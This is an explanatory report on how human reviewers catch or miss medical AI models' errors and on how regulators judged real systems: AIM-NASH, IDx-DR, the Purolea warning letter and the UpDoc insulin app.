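In aviation, a pilot's ability to take over can be part of the safety case, but the developer still needs evidence about the model and has to show that the pilot would have enough time. If the runway system fails five seconds before touchdown and the pilot needs eight seconds to notice and react, the aircraft will touch down before the pilot can take over.

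## Do human reviewers catch a model's errors, and do explanations help?

Under FDA's draft, having a doctor review Drug A's predictions may lower the model's influence and so its risk rating. This makes sense only if the doctor catches a good share of the model's errors. In several experiments, reviewers caught few errors, but a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows that people and a model can work well together.

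### How much a reviewer adds

In the earlier example, 50 participants would have the reaction, and a model with a sensitivity of 90% misses five of them. A doctor who catches 80% of those misses leaves one person in danger, while one who mostly defers to the model and catches 20% leaves four, even though both trials have the same safeguard on paper.

The benefit depends on how often the doctor is right when the model is wrong, which the doctor's general accuracy may not predict well. A doctor who spots 80% of reactions when working alone could still miss most of the five that the model misses, because both rely on the same laboratory values and the same patients are difficult for both. Seeing "low risk" on a screen may make the doctor even less likely to object.

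Doctors can also overrule the model when it is right. Let s be the model's sensitivity, c the share of its misses that the doctor catches, and w the share of its correct warnings that the doctor wrongly dismisses. The review reduces the number of missed reactions only if:

c × (1 − s) > w × s

When a model's sensitivity is 90%, a doctor reviewing its results does more good than harm only if the share of misses they catch is more than nine times the share of correct warnings they dismiss. A doctor who catches 80% of the misses must therefore dismiss fewer than 8.9% of the correct warnings, and one who catches 20% must dismiss fewer than 2.2%. A reviewer can more easily make the results worse as the model improves. At 99% sensitivity, even the doctor who catches 80% of the misses must dismiss fewer than 0.8% of the correct warnings.

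The sponsor could avoid this by letting doctors keep extra people in hospital but not send home anyone the model has flagged. The review then couldn't cause additional missed reactions, though some healthy participants would spend an unnecessary night on the ward.

The misses are also hard to find. The model in the example cleared 765 people, five of whom had the reaction, so a doctor would have to check an average of 153 cleared participants to find each miss. After a hundred correct predictions in a row, most people would probably check less carefully.

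### When the model is better than the reviewer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

On average, people and models together did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

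The right comparison depends on the context of use. If a doctor would make the decision anyway and a hospital is considering adding a model, the relevant comparison is with people alone, and people do better with the model. But if the model would otherwise decide alone, as in the original plan for Drug A, the sponsor needs to know whether the doctor improves on the model. Where the AI was better than people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46.

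Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one have little basis for overruling the AI. Predicting reactions to Drug A may be closer to the hotel-review task, because the drug is new and no doctor has much experience with it.

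The results varied widely between experiments, and many of the participants were online workers or students. The AI systems are also several years old. With stronger models, a reviewer probably lowers accuracy on more tasks. However, the analysis mostly measured overall performance, and a regulator may accept more false alarms to miss fewer reactions.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how often reviewers are right when the machine is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

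| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If doctors caught the errors of Drug A's model at these rates, about three to four of the five reactions it missed would still go undetected. Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. The product was simulated and was wrong unusually often, so the exact figures may not apply to a real clinic.

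Training people to use AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

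Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

The trial report attributes the gap to automation bias, but the trial compared doctors who received flawed advice with doctors who received correct advice, and had no group without AI. Some of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the control group, and even doctors who ignored the flawed advice would have lacked that help.

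Doctors can also underuse a good model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. A reviewer who ignores the model may catch its errors but will lose much of its benefit.

There is some evidence that doctors in real clinics don't simply copy what a model gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial that compared the notes of specialists who had a chatbot's help with those of specialists who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. However, this comparison can't show how the specialists would have handled a wrong assessment.

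### Whether explanations expose a faulty model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a larger American trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, did measure how clinicians performed without AI, and also tested whether explanations helped. The trial recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. They read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

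Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw images that highlighted what the model had relied on. The table gives the change from 73.0%, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
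| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did far more harm than the ordinary one did good. The explanations reduced that harm by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Given that range, explanations like these may help a little but are unlikely to undo most of the harm.

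The explanations often showed clear signs of the model's bias. For patients over 80, for example, they highlighted low bone density, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A developer who saw the same highlight in hundreds of images would probably become suspicious, but a clinician with one patient and a plausible prediction has much less reason to. This supports using explanations to find faults before a model goes into use.

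Explanations added little in a smaller study too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

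Language models can explain a diagnosis in words, which a doctor may find easier to check than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. Some worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The last column of the table below covers cases in which both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

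| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

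Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without the model's step-by-step reasoning (last column). This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that such reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Part of the gain probably arose because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step.

The researchers tried to separate the two effects. The reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that controlled for whether GPT-4 was right, but the advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. That restriction also removed the cases where the format made the most difference, so the question remains open. The evidence against the list of five is clearer, because radiologists shown the list were much more likely to go along with a wrong first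 choice, even though giving such a list looks like good medical practice.

### What developers write when a rule requires explanations

The explanations in these trials came from researchers who study the subject, but under a legal duty to explain, ordinary developers would write most of them. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested how well developers do this by asking 194 graduate students, most of whom had worked or interned in data science, to write explanations for a hypothetical device that screens for diabetic retinopathy. The students had to explain the system to its users, such as nurses, and a single result to the patient.

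In the first experiment, 124 students received one of six versions of a policy on explanations. Some versions were a sentence long and others had a detailed list of requirements, but the level of detail made little difference. In the second, 70 students received the detailed policy and lost marks if they ignored it.

Grading improved compliance with most of the requirements but barely improved the explanations. Across both experiments, the researchers judged that 88% of the explanations would probably make no sense to someone without a background in machine learning. In the first experiment, nearly all the explanations of individual results highlighted part of the eye image, often with no description of what the highlight meant. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. The policy also required plain language at an American eighth-grade level (age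 about 13 or 14), and only four explanations of individual results met that standard.

One of the better explanations told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition that could cause blindness, and that they should see an eye specialist urgently. It would have been useful without any account of how the model worked.

The researchers graded the explanations themselves and did not test them on nurses or patients. Unlike the students, a medical device company would have doctors and designers to consult. Still, the results suggest that if a regulator requires only an explanation, companies could produce documents that satisfy an inspector without helping anyone. A regulator could instead ask the company to show that nurses make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

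### What makes reviewers more careful

Checking a model's output takes effort, which usually seems wasted because the output is usually right. Some over-reliance is therefore reasonable, according to research summarised in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Showing the model's confidence or its most important inputs doesn't reliably help, and can make over-reliance worse. Explanations that contrast two possible answers reduce it, but they also lead people to reject more good advice.

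Asking people to decide before they see the model's answer can reduce over-reliance. For Drug A, a doctor would record "home" or "hospital", then see the prediction, and have to explain any change to the first answer. This takes extra time on every case, including the great majority where the doctor and the model agree. The sponsor also gets a record of how well its doctors do without the model.

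Warnings can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic-light rating and a score for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

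The traffic light is a second test, like the laboratory test for Drug A, and has the same weakness. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so another model had a good chance of spotting them. When a model makes its own mistake, others trained on similar data may make it too, and the light would then be green despite the error.

Reviewers may also need to find out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed. In a typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice or feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the papers included any condition with such feedback.

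When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the model together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people received both, the combination did better by 0.30, but this estimate is based on only 24 results and could be due to chance. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between the studies might explain the change. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because people can't learn which explanations to distrust if they never find out which predictions were wrong.

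Feedback would be easy to provide for Drug B, because an operator who passes a vial can weigh it and know within seconds whether the camera was right. A doctor in Drug A's trial learns of a mistake only when someone falls ill at home, which is rare. If the ward gives a flagged participant preventive treatment, the doctor never learns whether that participant would have been fine without the extra night. The sponsor could make up for this by training its doctors on records from earlier trials, where the outcomes are known.

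### Skills that may fade

A reviewer can catch a model's errors only if they can do the task without the model. Colonoscopy offers a way to measure whether that ability lasts. The doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

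Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics started using it for other patients. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after, as HMP Global Learning Network reported. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

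Because this study of 19 doctors was observational, other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period may also have differed in ways other than age and sex. The authors write only that regular exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it.

Even so, the possible loss of skill matters wherever a model's context of use relies on a human reviewer. A company might show that its doctors catch 80% of a model's errors in the month before launch, but that figure could be much lower two years later. Hospitals could check for this by having doctors do some sessions without AI and tracking their results. Those sessions would also keep doctors in practice for when the software is unavailable.

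### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people can work well with a model comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of breast cancer screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other kind, an AI system called Transpara first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth.

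Details in Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* may explain why this worked. Radiologists could see the risk score, but they read each mammogram before the software marked any suspicious areas, and it offered marks only for scores of 8 or above. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same people worked in both groups.

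The arrangement also limited the harm the model could do. If the model wrongly gave a mammogram a low score, one reader still examined it instead of two. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader, which gives a rough idea of how many cancers the trial risked missing.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
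| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The detection and workload figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They were the trial's main measure because they include the cancers that screening missed.

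With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily explain, so the evidence is less clear than the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* suggests. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not much worse, with a limit of 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was just within that limit, at 18% more.

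The gain in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit of AI, because some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening out of those plus the interval cancers, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Most of the gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Harmless ones are most likely among the 23 that had not spread into surrounding tissue. The other 53 were invasive, so harmless findings are unlikely to account for all of the gain.

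MASAI tested the whole procedure and had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how many of the model's errors the radiologists caught. The trial also used only one reading centre with experienced staff, one brand of mammography machine and one version of the software. Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening, according to Lund University. A region with less experienced radiologists would be using the model in a different context and should check its own results.

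The most useful feature for designing oversight is that the model's output determined how much human attention each mammogram received. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly recommend dividing a task so that people and AI each do the parts they are better at, but only three of the 106 experiments they analysed had tried this. Drug A's sponsor could also use its model to allocate human attention, by having two doctors assess participants near the cut-off and one assess everyone else.

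### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies call for, so the policies give a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. He also argued that the policies let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility, because they can blame the person who approved the output.

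A small change to the Drug A example shows how a rule like this could do harm. Suppose FDA accepts a model with a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% because a doctor reviews its outputs. The model now misses ten reactions instead of five. If the doctor catches 20% of them, eight people are in danger, compared with five if the better model were used with no doctor. The doctor would have to catch more than half of the misses for the weaker model to be the safer choice.

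Berger and colleagues think the usual experiments, which give reviewers no feedback or practice, make the combination of people and AI look worse than it could be. They also cite Hullman and colleagues, who argue that some studies don't give participants enough information to find the right answer. These are fair criticisms of the research, but many real reviewers don't get feedback or practice either.

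A weak safeguard can still be better than none. If the model stays the same and the doctor can only keep extra people in hospital, a review that catches one reaction in five is worth having. Green's objection applies when a company or agency gets something in return for the review, such as a lower risk rating or lighter testing.

People may also want a human in charge for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. A participant can tell a doctor about a medicine that is missing from the record, and someone has to answer for the decision if it goes wrong. These are good reasons to involve a doctor, but they don't justify accepting weaker evidence about the model.

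Green proposes institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that any planned human review works, and the public would then have a say. This could allow arrangements like MASAI, which had that evidence. FDA similarly asks sponsors to test the doctor and the model together.

### Testing whether oversight works

The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems but does not specify how many errors an effective overseer would catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without concrete standards, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant. A company could also choose an arrangement first and justify it afterwards as the best one possible.

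A proper test would have reviewers supervise the system for a set period while researchers count the errors the reviewers catch, miss or introduce. Drug A's model is wrong about one in every 153 participants it clears, so a test with 30 natural errors would need about 4,600 cleared participants. Planting errors is much quicker, but reviewers who know about the planted errors, or who see an error in one of every five cases, will probably look harder than they would in routine work.

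The test also has to be large. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 61% to 92%. If they catch 240 of 300, it narrows to about 75% to 84%. A large company could probably afford the second test, but a small one might not be able to.

Some of the harms that overseers are supposed to prevent have no agreed right answer to test against. Researchers can count missed reactions, but whether a hiring system treats people fairly depends on the definition of fairness, and the common definitions can't all be satisfied at once. Test results may also become outdated, and the same paper raises the question of whether companies should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

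It suggests starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the results are unclear. The decision to run an experiment might better depend on what the company gains from the human review. If a sponsor claims low model influence because a doctor checks the outputs, or a factory tests its camera less because an operator makes the decision, the regulator should ask how many errors that person catches. If the company doesn't use the review to justify less testing or oversight, a checklist may be enough.

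## What happened when regulators judged real systems?

Some of regulators' reasoning about real systems is public. EMA's opinion on AIM-NASH, a system that scores liver biopsies, is 71 pages long and covers topics from the training data to later updates.

### AIM-NASH in liver drug trials

MASH, formerly called NASH, is a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring (fibrosis). In trials of MASH drugs, pathologists score a sample of each patient's liver for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), ballooning of damaged cells (0 to 2), and fibrosis (0 to 4). The scores help determine who can join a trial and whether the drug worked. But pathologists often disagree. In one test, pairs of pathologists gave the same inflammation score only 45% of the time and the same fibrosis stage 62% of the time.

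EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) defines a context of use in which a single central pathologist may use AIM-NASH in phase 2 and phase 3 trials to select patients and measure results. This pathologist would replace a panel of three. The pathologist checks that the sample is usable, looks for signs of other diseases, and accepts or rejects each score. The laboratory must scan the slides on an Aperio AT2 scanner.

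PathAI, the US company that developed the system, trained it partly on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. Its main test used 1,501 biopsies from three earlier drug trials. Expert panels supplied the reference scores, and PathAI measured how well other scores agreed with them. The table shows weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

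| | Pathologists alone | Pathologists with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

PathAI had to show that pathologists using AIM-NASH were at most 0.1 worse than pathologists working alone. The assisted pathologists met that target on all four features and did clearly better on inflammation and ballooning, the two features pathologists disagree on most.

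The last two columns are almost identical, so the pathologists' review hardly changed the accuracy. This is probably largely because a pathologist who differs from AIM-NASH by one point still signs off its score. The slide goes to a second pathologist only if the difference is two points. In the test, pathologists disagreed by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, but by two points in fewer than 2%.

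A one-point difference in scoring can matter because MASH trials often count a one-stage improvement in fibrosis as a success. If a patient starts at stage 3, and after treatment AIM-NASH gives stage 2 where the pathologist would have given stage 3, the trial counts the patient as improved.

EMA accepted the two-point rule because it keeps pathologists' individual habits out of the scores. It also advised drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes when they use AIM-NASH's scores for the rejected slides instead of the human ones.

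FDA (2025) qualified AIM-NASH in December 2025 and described pathologists as "fully responsible for final interpretation". If a trial uses the workflow that EMA accepted, pathologists are responsible for some scores they would have given differently. They can still catch a spoiled sample or a second disease, but they are a weak check on ordinary scoring errors. So AIM-NASH's own accuracy is very important, and EMA had good reason to assess the scores it produced without a pathologist.

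The choice of scoring method can change the result of a trial. The benefit of the drug pegbelfermin was not statistically significant with pathologists' scores, but it became significant when PathAI rescored the finished trial with AIM-NASH. In a trial of semaglutide, the lower doses looked less effective after rescoring. EMA saw changes in both directions and no sign of systematic bias.

### Explanations and limits for AIM-NASH

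AIM-NASH can colour the areas of a slide where it has detected each feature. PathAI asked three pathologists to judge these overlays on 160 small image areas per feature, and wanted to be confident that the overlays succeeded at least 85% of the time. For ballooning, the success rate was 87%, but the lower end of the confidence interval was 83%, below the target, so the study formally failed. One pathologist put the rate at 72%.

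EMA accepted the overlays anyway, because experts are known to disagree about ballooning and the pathologist also examines the slide. The overlays only show where to look, and pathologists can switch them off. Pathologists in the main test rated them useful or very useful in 35% to 44% of cases. EMA's opinion does not compare PathAI's neural networks with a simpler, interpretable model, although EMA stated a preference in its 2024 reflection paper for transparent models where they work well enough.

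The opinion also shows how closely EMA ties acceptance to the use a company has tested. AIM-NASH agreed with the expert panels slightly more than pathologists alone did (0.753 against 0.705) on whether a patient had cirrhosis, the most severe stage. But EMA excluded the final assessment of cirrhosis in long trials from the context of use, because PathAI had not designed its study to confirm that use.

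Results for mild disease were weaker. Fewer than 1% of the biopsies had no fibrosis, and AIM-NASH missed the 0.1 target for separating stages 0 and 1 from the rest. Pathologists using AIM-NASH correctly identified 9.3 percentage points more of the patients at stages 2 and 3 than pathologists working alone, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the others. Many trials recruit patients at these two stages, so AIM-NASH could help a company fill a trial faster while letting in more patients at the wrong stage.

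These weaknesses would matter much more in an ordinary hospital, where many patients have mild disease and a wrong score could affect someone's treatment. The EU's device rules and the AI Act could also apply there. PathAI (2025) states that the system is not for diagnostic use. It also advertises the system as matching the accuracy of a consensus of pathologists, but EMA describes an exploratory comparison in which the system did slightly worse than a consensus, though within the 0.1 margin.

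EMA's qualification covers only the current, locked version of AIM-NASH. EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so a drug company has to document every later change to the tool, however small, in its application for approval. After major changes, PathAI may need a new qualification. PathAI says that in the US, drug companies can use the qualified tool without another FDA review of it.

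### IDx-DR, which works without a specialist

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, it was the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image or result.

The context of use was narrow. Primary care staff photographed the eyes of adults with diabetes using one camera, the Topcon NW400 (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). If the images were good enough, the software reported either that the patient had more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient did not and should return in 12 months.

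FDA reviewed a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, according to The Hospitalist. Sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity 89.5%. About 24% of the participants had the condition. At that rate, a clinic that screens 1,000 people would get roughly these results:

| | Referred to a specialist | Told to return in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than mild retinopathy | 210 | 30 |
| No more than mild retinopathy | 80 | 680 |

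A specialist would soon identify the 80 false alarms, but nobody would look again at the 30 missed cases until the next screening. FDA put the device in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes, according to the consultancy Innolitics' copy of FDA's summary, *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*. Missing one case in eight was probably acceptable because the disease usually develops slowly and many people with diabetes don't get regular eye examinations. The same miss rate would be alarming in the Drug A trial, where the reaction comes within a day.

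IDx-DR gives no reasons for either answer. A family doctor who can't read retinal photographs would have little use for a heat map anyway, so the case for IDx-DR rested on how well it performed in clinics like those that would use it. Testing it there also showed that ordinary staff could take good enough photographs for about 96% of participants. By comparison, the Google system in Thailand rejected more than a fifth of the images. A clinic with poor lighting and a different camera would be a new context for IDx-DR, and the American result would be weak evidence of how well it would work there.

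In June 2022, FDA cleared a later version, IDx-DR v2.3, after the company tested it on data from the original study. Sensitivity was 87.7% (95% confidence interval 82.2% to 92.0%) and specificity was 90.1%, according to Innolitics (2022). Reusing the same data is a sensible way to check that an update hasn't made the software worse, but it gives no new information about how it performs in other clinics.

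Competitors followed the same route. AEYE-DS, cleared in November 2022, had a sensitivity of 93.0% and a specificity of 91.4% in a study of 531 people (Innolitics, 2022). It also has to be used with the Topcon NW400, and only for adults with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. FDA has since cleared a version of EyeArt, another system of this type. These studies measured accuracy before clearance, so they can't show how many cases the systems have missed in everyday use.

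### The warning letter to Purolea

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, had no agreed context of use for its AI. According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, the company told inspectors that it used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records. When the inspectors pointed out that it had distributed drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should, the company replied that it hadn't known of this requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it.

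FDA cited Purolea for failing to review the documents. If it resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

FDA's case in the letter rests on manufacturing rules that apply whether a person or a machine writes the documents. The letter contains no error rate for the agents, and FDA did not ask for tests of them or for an explanation of how they worked. An explanation would probably not have helped, since it could only have covered what the agent wrote, and the problem was something the agent left out. The company needed a reviewer who already knew the rules or could check the documents against a list of them.

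The AI section is a small part of the letter. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building. The company had released products without testing them for microbes, and had not properly tested ingredients at risk of a type of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. It was selling unapproved products for shingles and genital herpes. FDA would probably have sent a warning letter even if a person had written every document.

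Manufacturing Chemist described the case as apparently the first enforcement action to name AI misuse as a violation of drug manufacturing rules. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counted it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, which can also be right because a letter can mention AI without naming its misuse as a violation. An attorney quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) said the letter did not mean that FDA was against AI.

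The same agents might have needed no such review if Purolea had used them to write job advertisements, where a mistake would not have affected the quality of a drug. The phrase "any output" should also be read in context. FDA was writing to one company, mainly about procedures and specifications, and a mistake in a specification can affect every batch made under it. Applied literally to Drug B's camera system, the phrase would require someone to clear the result for every vial.

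### UpDoc and its fixed dosing rule

UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, and its entry in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, number K253281, classifies it as a drug dose calculator. In June 2026, its maker announced that the app uses "patient-facing large language models" and presented it as the first FDA-cleared AI platform of its kind, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026).

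FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* (Innolitics, 2025) describes an app in which patients record their blood glucose, meals, symptoms and medication by typing or speaking. The app can also receive readings from a glucose monitor. It then gives patients instructions from their treatment plan, using a fixed algorithm to calculate the dose from limits that a health professional has set. The app is not for people with type 1 diabetes.

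The law firm Steptoe explains in *The Weekly Inference* that UpDoc's language model handles the conversation and has no part in the dosing logic. This helps reconcile the company's announcement with a September 2026 trade report that no marketed device uses generative AI in a regulated way. FDA did clear a device with a conversational interface, but the database classification reflects the dose calculation. Another law firm, McGuireWoods, describes the interface as a module for collecting data. Whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device depends on whether the conversation is part of the regulated function.

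The design makes the dosing easy to explain and test. A doctor can read the rule and see why it gave a particular dose. A rule that depends on one whole-number glucose reading from 40 to 400 has 361 possible inputs, so a tester can try them all, whereas the ways a patient might describe a reading are too many to test.

A fixed rule also can't correct a wrong input. Suppose a doctor's plan lowers the insulin dose when glucose is below 70 and raises it when glucose is above 130. A patient says "sixty-five", but the app records 165. The rule then raises the dose for someone whose blood sugar is already low. The app could reduce this risk by repeating the number back to the patient or taking readings only from a glucose monitor. The wording of the instructions matters too, because "increase by two units" and "increase to two units" can mean very different doses.

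A convincing test would therefore cover the whole path from what the patient says to the insulin dose they inject. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* traces UpDoc to a Stanford-led randomised trial of a voice-based system for adjusting insulin, published in December 2023. The trial is relevant evidence, but the language models and the app may have changed since.

The health professional's main role is to set the plan in advance rather than to check each dose, so the patient is the person most likely to notice a strange instruction.

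FDA's clearance letter also covers a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc. Even so, if a language model chose the dose itself, the company would almost certainly need a new submission and much more evidence about the model. FDA is still seeking comments on a framework for devices that generate medical advice this way.

### What the frameworks would have predicted

FDA's draft for drug companies does not directly apply to any of these decisions. The IDx-DR decision came seven years earlier, UpDoc is a medical device, AIM-NASH went through a separate qualification process, and the Purolea letter enforced existing manufacturing rules. The draft's two ratings can still be compared with what the regulators did. The ratings below are rough estimates, not the regulators' own.

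| | Model influence | Decision consequence | What the regulator accepted or required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIM-NASH | Medium on paper, high in practice | High, because the scores can affect a drug's approval | Tests of the model alone and with pathologists |
| IDx-DR | High | Medium, with another screening in a year | A study in primary care, with no specialist reading each image |
| Purolea's AI agents | High, because nobody reviewed the documents properly | High | Human clearance of every output |
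| UpDoc's language model | Low for the dosing rule, higher for the data it receives | High, because a wrong insulin dose can kill | A fixed dosing rule with limits set by a health professional |

The cases mostly fit the risk matrix. IDx-DR needed a study in realistic conditions because it gave its answer without a clinician's interpretation, and UpDoc's designers kept the language model out of the dose calculation. The regulators also accepted neural networks without requiring a full explanation of each result, as the written frameworks allow.

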